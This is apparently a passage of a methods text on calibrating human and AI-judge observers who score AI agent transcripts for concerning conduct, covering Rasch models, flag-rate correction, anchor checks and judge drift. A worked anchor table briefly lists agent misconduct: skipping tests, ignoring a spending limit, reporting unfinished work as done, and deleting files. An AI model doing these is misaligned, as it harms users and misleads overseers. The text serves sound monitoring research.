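A positive shift means an expert places every party too far right, and a stretch above 1 means the expert exaggerates the distances between parties. The model estimates the shifts, stretches and true positions together. To correct a placement, the analyst subtracts the shift and divides by the stretch.

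North American experts had an average shift of −0.14 and Latin American experts one of +0.09, on a scale where the parties' positions had a standard deviation of 0.81. Stretch was greatest in Israel, at 1.17, so a placement of 1.0 there becomes 0.85. In Australia it was 0.95, and a placement of 1.0 becomes 1.05. (The article's conclusion swaps these two countries, apparently by mistake.)

The corrected positions correlated at 0.992 with the raw averages. When both sets of scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the correction moved parties by 0.022 on average and by at most 0.099, compared with a standard deviation of 0.22. De la Cerda and colleagues conclude that raw scores are usable within a region but that comparisons between regions need more care. The shifts support this. The difference between North and Latin American experts was 0.23, more than a quarter of a standard deviation.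 A correlation across 434 very different parties can stay close to 1 despite an error of that size.

Raw scores from AI evaluators probably won't hold up as well. The most lenient and most severe of Sunkavalli's judges differed by 1.2 standard deviations of the human essay scores, about four times the difference between the two groups of political scientists.

De la Cerda and colleagues wanted to find as much difference between experts as the data contained, so they chose a version of the model that does not pull experts' estimates towards the average. They think a version that does would almost certainly produce better corrected positions, for the same reason that a partial adjustment can work better than a full one. The two versions gave largely consistent results.

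### The many-facet Rasch model

An offset is easy to calculate when every observer has scored every anchor. When the overlap is irregular, or observers score several criteria, a *many-facet Rasch model* can estimate everything together. Test designers write it with a minus sign before severity, because a severe examiner gives lower marks. For concerning conduct, where severe observers give higher scores, the model is

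log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = conduct + severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold<sub>k</sub>

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the observer gives a score of k, and the threshold shows how hard it is to move from k − 1 to k. The model uses only the scores that exist, so every observer doesn't need to score every transcript, as long as shared transcripts link all the observers directly or indirectly.

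The unit of the scale is the *logit*. An observer who is one logit more severe has 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores. For yes-or-no flags, this raises a 50% chance of flagging a transcript to 73%, but a 5% chance only to 12.5%. The same difference in severity therefore has a smaller effect near the ends of the scoring range, and the model cannot predict an impossible score such as −1.

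Eckes's examination data show why raw averages can mislead when observers score different material. Rater 14 gave an average score of 3.45 and rater 10 an average of 3.48, so they look equally strict. But the model estimated rater 14's severity at 1.83 logits above average and rater 10's at 1.02 logits below. Rater 14 had received better essays, and adjusting for the examinees each had rated changed the averages to 3.15 for rater 14 and 3.94 for rater 10. All 18 raters had extensive training, but their severities still covered a range of 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range in the examinees' proficiency.

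Few readers can interpret logits, so analysts usually convert the results back to the original scale. A *fair average* is the score an observer of average severity would be expected to give.

If every observer has scored the same anchors, a Rasch model may add little. Sunkavalli estimated the severity of 12 judges with a Rasch model and with simple differences from the human average, and both methods put the judges in the same order. For A and B, an evaluator can explain the offset in one line and would gain little by replacing it with the model.

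Adjusting for severity also leaves disagreements about particular cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 small open-weight language models. The quality estimates from the people's ratings and the language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.37. For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings deviated from the Rasch model's predictions. These deviations had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and language models. When they compared only the three human experts with the larger language models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for the deviations stayed at 0.09. Even judges that rank summaries much as experts do can therefore deviate from the Rasch predictions in different cases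 than the experts do.

### Thresholds for each observer

The basic Rasch model assumes that all observers use the steps of the scale in the same way. B may instead need little evidence to move from 2 to 3 but a great deal to move from 7 to 8. An ordinal model can allow for this by giving each observer separate thresholds:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = conduct + severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold<sub>k</sub> of this observer

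V-Dem's model of expert ratings also gives each expert separate thresholds, although its formula differs. The drawback is the number of values to estimate. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds, so 25 anchors provide only two or three scores per threshold for each observer. De la Cerda and colleagues decided against such a model partly because their data were too sparse and partly because it would not have given them separate estimates of shift and stretch. Evaluators who want to use one can merge scores into four or five categories, or use starting assumptions that keep observers' thresholds similar unless the data show otherwise.

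*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a model with rater-specific thresholds to human ratings of AI systems. In the data, which OpenAI released, 15 raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, each from 1 to 7. The sources were mostly language models with different training, plus human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. Some raters were consistently harsh or lenient, and rater 10 also kept mostly to the middle of the scale.

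In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of similar articles. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that relying on raw averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

The change in ranking is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. One of the two AI models had already moved to second place among the AI systems in a simpler statistical model that ignored who the raters were, so part of the change came from replacing the raw averages with a different kind of scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate statistical model to each source of summaries, because they could not estimate one model for all the sources. Separate models have separate zero points, so the new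 ranking depends on the assumption used to align them. Nothing in the data shows which ranking is correct, and the researchers describe their results as a proof of concept.

### Estimating everything together or fixing the anchors first

In *joint estimation*, the analyst fits one model to all the scores to estimate the level of conduct in the anchors and every observer's severity together. This uses all the information, but adding an observer slightly changes everyone's results, including those already published.

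The alternative is to estimate the anchors' values once and hold them fixed, so that later scores affect only the new observers' severities. Published results then stay the same, but any error in the fixed values affects the severity estimate of every observer who joins later. Suppose four pilot scorers set the values, and severity varies between such scorers with a standard deviation of 1.0. Their average standard would typically be 1.0/√4 = 0.5 points away from that of a very large panel. This error would affect any claim that an observer is harsher than the expert standard, but not comparisons between observers.

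Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the fixed human scale for the hate-speech comments, and also let the models' ratings set a scale of their own. The models' order of the comments correlated at 0.916 with the human order, but the general question about hate speech and the one about dehumanisation swapped places in the ranking of difficulty. The two scales had no common zero, so the researchers could compare them only by lining up the question about sentiment. An evaluation that uses only judge models and estimates everything jointly will also produce the models' own scale, which may not measure what the rubric's writers intended.

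A sensible routine is to estimate everything jointly in the first round and then fix the anchors' values for observers who join later.

### Correcting flag rates

Yes-or-no flags need a different correction, because an observer can make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of transcripts with misconduct that the observer flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean transcripts that the observer leaves unflagged. Together they determine the flag rate:

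flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If an observer flags 12% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. Among 200 transcripts, about 15 of the 24 flags would be correct and 9 false, and the observer would have missed about 4 cases.

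Subtracting an offset, as in the earlier example with flags, works only if the anchors contain about as much misconduct as the setting does. Suppose 40% of the anchors show misconduct. The same observer would flag 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35% of them, which looks like 5 points too few. Adding 5 points to the raw figure of 12% would give 17%, which is even further from the true 9.3%. The sensitivity and specificity formula does not have this problem. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the two sets of data had different true rates.

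The drawback is that someone has to establish which anchors really show misconduct. A's flags are not a good substitute, because a larger share of them are mistakes when misconduct is rare. B's rate of agreement with A would therefore change from one setting to another even if neither observer had changed.

#### How precise the correction is

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

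[ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flag rate in n ordinary transcripts, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The anchors consist of c clean transcripts and m with misconduct. With 200 ordinary transcripts and 100 anchors, half of them clean, the estimate of 9.3% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Under a rule by Lee and colleagues for dividing the anchors, the split would be about 79 clean and 21 with misconduct, which lowers the standard error to 4.4 points. Clean anchors matter more here because misconduct is rare, so a small error in the estimated false-flag rate affects nearly every transcript. With 20 clean anchors and 5 with misconduct, the standard error is 7 points.

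The correction can therefore make the estimate less accurate. The raw rate of 12% is 2.7 points too high and has a sampling error of 2.3 points, for a typical total error of 3.5 points. With 100 anchors, the corrected rate has a larger error than this, and it would take more than 330 anchors to make the error smaller. The raw rate is less accurate when the true rate is further from 20%, where this observer's false flags and missed cases cancel out.

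Evaluators should also consider having experts judge ordinary transcripts directly. Expert verdicts on 100 randomly chosen transcripts from the setting would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 2.9 points, without using the observer. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same human labels directly, but a judge was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The advantage of anchors is that the same 100 expert verdicts can be used for every observer, whereas direct judgement would need a new sample for each setting.

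#### When the correction goes wrong

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for an observer who flags at random. With a value of 0.75, an error in the flag rate grows by a third, and with 0.2 it grows fivefold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can reverse a comparison. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a judge model marked each answer correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. By the judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points lower, and after a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points lower. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from 19 to 49 points lower, which wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma.

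This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A method that used separate human labels for each model, and did not divide by this value, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which had the right sign but overstated the difference. In mathematics, the judge did better and its error rates for the two models were not clearly different, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

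A common anchor set also provides error rates that the analyst applies to every setting. Evaluators should therefore report the correction's denominator for each observer, and should not rely on the correction when that denominator is small. Even if the denominator is large on the anchors, the observer's error rates may differ elsewhere.

### Reporting the results

A report should give the raw scores alongside the adjusted ones, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the adjustment. The table gives both for A and B, with 25 anchors and 200 ordinary transcripts per setting.

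| | Customer service | Coding | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) |
| Offset, on A's scale | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) |
| Linear equating, on A's scale | 4.0 | 4.44 | 0.44 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| Linear equating, on B's scale | 4.95 | 5.5 | 0.55 (−0.2 to 1.3) |

The raw gap has the narrowest interval only because that interval leaves out the difference in severity. All three adjusted gaps are compatible with no difference in conduct, so the choice of method does not affect the conclusion here. The evaluator should choose the main method before seeing the results and report whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

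For simple averages, the analyst can combine the standard errors by hand. For other methods, the *bootstrap* is easier. It repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Each time, the analyst draws 25 anchors with replacement, keeping A's and B's scores for each anchor together, and separately draws 200 ordinary transcripts from each setting. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. Fiedler uses this procedure for flag rates and recommends stating which sources of chance an interval covers. The intervals in the table cover the choice of anchors and ordinary transcripts, but not the possibility that B's severity differs between coding and the anchors.

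The report should also name the reference and the method, and give each observer's estimated severity with its standard error and the number of anchors used to estimate it. For flags, it should give the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and the numbers of clean and misconduct anchors. Where confidentiality allows, the evaluator should publish every observer's score on every anchor, even if the transcripts have to stay private. Readers can then repeat the adjustment with another reference or method. For ten observers and 25 anchors, this takes a table of 250 numbers.

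## Checking the anchors across observers and over time

An offset is an average, so it can hide an anchor on which two observers disagree for reasons unrelated to their general strictness. Test designers call it *differential functioning* when one observer scores a transcript, or a type of transcript, unusually harshly or leniently given their general strictness. Analysts should check for this before they adjust any scores, and repeat the check over time because the observers, the anchors and the rubric can all change.

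### Finding anchors that work differently for one observer

The simplest check is to plot A's anchor scores on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. If B is one point harsher throughout, the dots scatter around a line one point above the diagonal. Any dot far from that line marks an anchor worth rereading. If there are several, those anchors may show the same type of conduct. A line steeper or flatter than the diagonal suggests that the two observers spread their scores differently.

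Suppose A and B have scored only five anchors.

| Anchor | A | B | B − A | Offset without this anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent gives a wrong refund date | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2. Agent skips a test | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3. Agent ignores a spending limit | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4. Agent reports unfinished work as done | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5. Agent deletes old files | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.75 |

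The offset is 1.6 with all five anchors and 0.75 without the fifth. The raw gap between coding and customer service is 1.5, so including the fifth anchor changes the adjusted gap from 0.75 to −0.1 and reverses which setting appears worse.

A and B also order the fourth and fifth anchors differently. A scores the fifth two points lower than the fourth, and B scores it two points higher. Small reversals mean little, because if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier examples, B will reverse about a third of the pairs that A scores one point apart. But a four-point swing between two particular anchors would occur by chance only about 6% of the time.

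A formal test should compare each anchor with the others, not with an average that includes it. The fifth anchor's difference of 5 is only 1.7 standard deviations above the overall average, because it raises both the average and the standard deviation. With five anchors, no difference can ever be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average, however extreme it is. The other four differences have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Compared with them, the fifth is too high by 4.25 points, with a standard error of

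0.5 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.56

Four anchors give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so a departure of 7.6 standard errors is not decisive. If the true standard deviation is 1.5, the departure is only 2.5 standard errors, and the chance that at least one of five sound anchors would depart this far is about 6%. That is a good reason to reread the transcript, but not to delete it automatically.

With 25 anchors, a test at the usual 5% level will flag one or two sound anchors by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the analyst needs a threshold of about 3.1 standard errors, or 4.7 points, and few faulty anchors will differ by that much. Testing anchors in groups, by type of conduct, is more effective. In the earlier example, B was 0.5 points harsher than A on 20 anchors and 3.0 points harsher on five that showed deleted files. Each of the five differs from the rest by only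 about 1.6 standard errors, but as a group they differ from the other 20 by 3.3 standard errors. The analyst should choose the groups in advance, for example by the types of conduct used to select the anchors, because groups chosen after looking at the scores will nearly always show some difference.

A larger panel makes the cause easier to find. The analyst subtracts the anchor's average across all observers from each score, then corrects for how much harsher or more lenient that observer generally is than the panel. If only one observer has a large remainder on an anchor, that observer probably read it differently. If several observers have large remainders in both directions, the transcript is probably ambiguous.

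### Deciding which anchors to remove

The right response to a suspect anchor depends on why the observers disagree. If A's copy of the fifth transcript is missing the message in which the user asked the agent to keep the files, the evaluator should remove the anchor, or correct it and have both observers score it again. B may also have made a mistake, which is easy to check if B is a judge model that can score the transcript several more times. But if B knows software and takes deletions more seriously than A does, the disagreement is part of B's severity.

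Whether to remove anchors of the last kind depends on how common the conduct is. If files are deleted in only 2% of coding sessions, as assumed earlier, the offset of 0.5 from the 20 ordinary anchors is nearly right. If deletions occur in 20% of sessions, B's average severity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.0. The full set then gives the right offset, and removing the five anchors halves it. If the evaluator knows roughly how common each type of conduct is, weighting the types by frequency is better than keeping or removing all five.

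Removing an anchor changes the offset, which may make another anchor look suspect. Test designers therefore repeat the tests until the set of anchors stops changing, a procedure they call *purification*. Purification taken too far leaves only the anchors on which the observers differ by the same amount, and these are unlikely to represent the observers' ordinary work. It also makes the offset look more precise than it is. Suppose an analyst drops every anchor whose difference is more than one standard deviation from the average. About 17 of 25 anchors remain, and the standard deviation of their differences falls from 1.5 to about 0.8. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 0.20, although the true error is still at least 0.30. Evaluators should set the removal rule beforehand and report the offset with and without the removed anchors.

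None of these tests can detect a misreading that affects most of the anchors. Suppose B thinks that "concerning conduct" includes failing at the task, and the agent fails in 20 of the 25 anchors. B scores those 20 anchors 2.0 points higher than A does and agrees with A on the other five. The offset is 1.6, and the five anchors that B read correctly look faulty. Removing them raises the offset to 2.0. If the agent fails in only 30% of coding sessions, B scores those sessions just 0.6 points higher than A on average, so purification has made the error worse. The evaluator cannot tell from the scores which group B misread, but can ask observers for a one-sentence reason for each anchor score and read a few from every type of conduct once scoring is finished.

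### Nine language models on a human scale

The hate-speech study by Sachdeva and Boudol shows how much a single severity figure can leave out. All nine models were harsher than the median human rater, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the zero point of the scale, at 0.18 logits on the harsher side, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest from it, at 1.27. (The paper uses "severity" in the opposite sense, so its more severe raters are slower to flag a comment.)

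Sachdeva and Boudol then tested whether each model's severity was the same for all ten survey questions. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from the model's overall severity. Chance would explain about nine, even at the lenient 10% level. All nine models were harsher than expected on the general question of whether a comment was hate speech. Most were more lenient than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, as they were on the larger set of comments. A single offset for all questions would therefore correct too little on the hate speech question and too much on the other three.

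Individual comments suggest why. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. About 65% of human raters considered it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. Roughly 88% of each group called it violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the questions about extreme speech more literally, while applying the general label to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group. An evaluator who reads the anchors with the largest disagreements may similarly find that observers interpret a rubric term differently.

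The order of the questions mattered too. When the researchers reversed it, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, most models flagged content less readily. The change was statistically significant for four of the nine models, the four that ranked lowest on a general index of capability. The largest shift, 0.61 logits for GPT-OSS 120B, nearly halved its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. A shift of that size is enough to move the second-harshest model to about where GPT-5.4, the mildest, had been. Evaluators who change the order of the criteria should therefore have a judge model score the anchors again.

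The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models were harsher than expected on comments about Muslims, and they were generally more lenient on comments about gay people. On comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to be more lenient than expected and the less capable ones harsher. These differences are relative to human ratings, which may also be biased, so they do not show whether the models or the people judged each group fairly.

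*Rating the Raters* used 5,990 comments to analyze target groups. With 25 anchors, an evaluator could detect only a few large effects of this kind, so finding no suspicious anchors is not evidence that severity is uniform.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

*Drift* is a change over time in an observer's severity or in how an anchor works. Evaluators can check for it by having observers score the same anchors again, but the way the anchors are presented may also change the scores. The classic case is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students. Its reading results fell steeply from 1984 to 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in how the test was run, but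 could not estimate their effect from the existing data.

A government panel of 15 experts also looked into the decline. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. Most of the panel thought such changes had lowered the scores of weaker students, and that the 1984 results may have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

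The existing scores could not settle the argument, because both explanations predicted a fall. NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students in 1988, which Education Week (1988) calls a "bridge". Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they concluded the steep fall probably appeared because the 1986 test asked the 1984 questions in a different context. The researchers' advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also found that reading declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and then recovered, but did not fully understand this. NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its report on trends.

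Something similar seems to have happened in Florida in 2006, when the share of third-graders who met the required standard changed unusually. The testing centre Buros thought the new placement of the anchor questions was by far the most likely cause, though it expected that some real improvement had contributed.

Observers of AI systems could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose B first scores 25 anchors mixed in with 200 ordinary transcripts, and six months later scores the same anchors in one afternoon without the ordinary transcripts. If the scores rise, B may have become harsher or may be reacting to a long, uninterrupted run of misconduct. The evaluator should keep the proportion of anchors, the instructions and the scoring software the same. If one of these must change, the evaluator can copy NAEP's bridge by using the old and new arrangements at the same time, each for a random half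 of the anchors.

### Observer, anchor and rubric drift

Even when the presentation stays the same, scores can change for several reasons:

change in a score = drift in the observer + drift in the anchor + effect of the rubric + noise

A change in the AI system under evaluation cannot shift the anchor scores, because the anchors are fixed records of past sessions. The other causes of a shift produce different patterns when several observers rescore the anchors.

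| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One observer moves by a similar amount on nearly every anchor | Drift in that observer |
| All observers move on the same few anchors | Those anchors are outdated |
| One observer moves closer to the reference on old anchors, but not on fresh ones | The old anchors or their scores have leaked to that observer |
| An observer repeats old scores exactly, but has moved on fresh anchors | The observer remembers the old anchors |
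| Observers who used to disagree about an anchor all give it the same score | The anchor has become too easy |
| All observers move on one criterion, or on every anchor, after the same date | A change in the rubric, or in something else they share |

An anchor becomes outdated when its content no longer means what it did. For example, an agent sending an email without asking might once have alarmed observers, but seem normal once users routinely permit it. An anchor becomes too easy when every observer recognises what is wrong with it and agrees how bad it is. Such an anchor may still represent ordinary work, but it is of little help in showing which observers are stricter.

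Leaks and memory are a particular problem because they make an observer look more accurate or more stable than it is. Fresh anchors are the only reliable check on either, so every repeat scoring should include some.

The last pattern in the table is ambiguous. If all observers become 0.5 points harsher on every anchor, the evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone whether the rubric changed or the observers drifted together. The evaluator needs a dated record of every change to the rubric, prompt and training. With judge models, the evaluator can also test the causes separately. Suppose B is a judge model, and its developer releases a new version in the same month that the evaluator revises the rubric. The evaluator runs both versions on the anchors with both rubrics and gets these averages.

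| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the model | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| New version of the model | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The new rubric raises the scores by 0.3 with either version, and the new version raises them by 0.8 with either rubric. If the last figure had been 6.8, the new rubric would have affected the new version more than the old one, and the evaluator could not have added the two effects.

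This comparison requires access to the old version, which the provider may withdraw. The provider of Claude Sonnet 4 restricted access to it partway through the study for *LLM Judges as Raters*. Evaluators should run the comparison as soon as they hear that a provider intends to retire a model.

### New versions of judge models

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer model versions on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs, severity differed between versions by more than chance could explain.

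| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points harsher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points harsher |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points harsher |

Even within one model family, the shifts went in different directions. Sonnet first became more lenient and then much harsher, so an evaluator cannot predict the next shift from the last one. Across the 33 models in *Rating the Raters*, more capable models tended to flag hateful content less readily (a correlation of 0.52), but individual models varied too much for this trend to replace measurement. Sunkavalli used all his models through one hosting platform, so he could not tell how much of each shift came from the model and how much from the software that ran it, though both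 matter to an evaluator who uses a hosted judge.

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its average essay score fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, with no change in the students' writing. In a simulation, using 100 human-scored essays to estimate each version's severity removed this false decline on average, though a single correction was typically off by 6.6 points.

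Sunkavalli's test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time with 20 rescored essays, and the smallest shift 99% of the time with about 100. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. The 99% figure implies that the paired differences for the two Opus models had a standard deviation of around 45 points, so about 45 essays should be enough to detect that shift 80% of the time, while 20 would miss it more than half the time.

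Tracking a judge's agreement with human scores worked less well. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time. It also didn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient, which the evaluator would need to know to correct the scores.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli checked for this by having every judge score the same 12 essays at three points in the study, with randomness turned off. These checks revealed that Sonnet 4 had stopped responding, but that did not test how well they detect a silent change in scoring. The method should work best with a judge that always gives the same essay the same score when randomness is off, because any changed score then means that the model or its software has changed.

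### Gradual drift in human raters

People usually change more gradually. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes a statistical model in which a rater's severity in each period starts from its value in the period before:

severity now = severity in the previous period + random change

The random changes average zero. Their standard deviation, which the model estimates separately for each rater, measures how much that rater drifts. Because the model uses information from neighbouring periods, it can estimate severity from fewer scores per period. In simulations with two raters for each performance, its average error in severity was 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a version that treated each period separately. Raters' initial severities in these simulations had a standard deviation of 1.

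Uto also tested the model on real scores. Ten raters each marked 134 student essays over four days, in random order. Five more marked them under special instructions. One of them was told to become steadily stricter, giving lower marks, and another to become steadily more lenient. The model recovered both patterns, with the first rater's severity rising from −1.19 to 0.32 and the second's falling from 0.73 to −0.03.

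Most of the ten ordinary raters barely moved, with drift between 0.10 and 0.17. But one had a drift of 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 of the rater who was deliberately becoming more lenient. The ordinary rater moved back and forth and ended 0.22 from the starting point, while the increasingly lenient rater moved 0.76 in one direction. Analysts should therefore look at how a rater's severity changed over time as well as at the drift figure. Back-and-forth movement largely cancels out over a round of scoring, but steady movement makes later transcripts look better or worse than earlier ones.

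The model suits human observers better than AI judges, whose severity can change suddenly. If an analyst enters a new version of a judge as the same observer at a later date, the model will treat some of the change as noise and pull the two versions' severity estimates closer together. The analyst should enter the new version as a new observer.

An observer can also change without becoming harsher or more lenient. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) lets a rater's ability to tell good cases from bad ones change gradually, through learning or fatigue, and lets each score depend on the case the rater saw just before. A tired observer who gives everything a 5 may have the same average as before, and so the same offset. The analyst can check whether the observer's anchor scores are less spread out than before or correlate less with those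 from the previous round.

### Maintaining the set

A judge model should score the anchors again whenever its version, prompt, rubric or hosting platform changes, before the evaluator uses any of its new scores. A monthly check in between will catch unannounced changes. Rescoring is cheap for short texts. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for more than 110,000 calls to score essays, less than half a cent each, but agent transcripts are much longer and would cost more. Human observers might score a batch of anchors at the beginning, middle and end of each round, with different anchors in each batch where possible, so that they are less likely to rely on memory of earlier scores.

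The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift that would matter. Any drift in B that nobody corrects goes straight into the gap between coding and customer service. If a change of 1.0 in that gap would affect a decision, the evaluator might want to catch any drift of 0.5 or more. To do so 80% of the time,

number of anchors = (2.8 × standard deviation of the changes / smallest shift that matters)²

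The standard deviation here is that of the differences between an observer's earlier and later scores on the same anchors. In Sunkavalli's study, it was equivalent to 0.5 to 1.0 on a 0-to-10 scale. If it is 1.0, the evaluator needs 32 anchors to detect a drift of 0.5 and 88 to detect a drift of 0.3.

The trigger for action should be lower than the smallest shift that matters. With a trigger of 0.5, a true drift of 0.5 would be detected only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. With 32 anchors, a trigger of 0.35 detects a drift of 0.5 about 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of checks. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, so the first response to an alarm should be a second check with anchors from the reserve.

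If the second check confirms the drift, the evaluator should estimate a new offset for the scores B gave after the change. This is straightforward if the evaluator knows the date of the change, as is usually the case with a new version. If B drifted by 0.6 at some point between March and September, the scores from that period could be wrong by anything from zero to 0.6, and more frequent checks would narrow that range. With a judge model, the simplest solution is often to have one version rescore all the ordinary transcripts.

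#### Replacing anchors

Anchors become less useful over time even if observers stay consistent. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that NAEP published about half of its questions after the first reading and mathematics tests and never used them again. By the early 1980s, the shrinking supply of unpublished questions was one of the main reasons for calls to redesign the assessment. An evaluator who publishes anchors should likewise retire them, and add new candidates to the reserve at the same rate.

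Observers should score new anchors alongside the old ones for at least one round before dropping the old ones. Moses lists this design as common-item equating to a calibrated pool, in which the old items place the new ones on the existing scale. Rothman reports that, after the reading anomaly, Zwick and colleagues recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only once they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

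Replacing anchors does not affect the current offset between A and B, as long as both score the new set. It does add error to estimates of how much B has changed since the first round. If the changes in B's scores on individual anchors are mostly random inconsistency, the standard error of B's total change is

(standard deviation of the changes / *n*) × √(*n* + *r*)

Here *n* is the number of anchors in use at any time and *r* is the total number replaced so far. The table uses 25 anchors and a standard deviation of 1.0.

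| Anchors replaced so far | Standard error of B's total change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.45 |

Replacing five anchors a year adds little error each year, but the standard error would more than double over 20 years. Replacing anchors without an overlapping round is much worse, because the new ones may show better or worse conduct than the old ones. Replacing all 25 at once without overlap would add an error of about 0.57, the same as when two observers score separate samples. Keeping a few unpublished anchors for as long as possible slows the build-up of error.

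The same approach works when the evaluator has to revise the rubric or the scoring procedure. When NAEP updated its long-term trend tests in 2003–04, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel. Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points, and NAEP continued its trends in reading and mathematics. The science trend ended after 1999 because the questions were seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements. An evaluator may face the same problem if AI agents change so much that the old anchors no longer resemble anything observers see in their ordinary work. It is then better to start a new series, with one round in which observers score both the old and new anchors, than to keep replacing anchors and present the results as a single trend.

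## Judging whether severity measured on anchors holds in an observer's own setting

The anchors can pass every check and still give the wrong offset for ordinary transcripts, because B's severity on the anchors may not transfer to coding. To allow for this, the equation for an observer's average needs another term:

average score = conduct in the setting + severity on the anchors + extra severity in the setting + noise

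B's *extra severity* is how much harsher B is on coding transcripts than on the anchors, both measured against A. Statisticians call it an observer-by-setting interaction. A is the reference, so A has no extra severity.

Leaving out noise, B's two averages are

coding: 5.5 = conduct in coding + severity on the anchors + extra severity

anchors: 5.2 = conduct in the anchors + severity on the anchors

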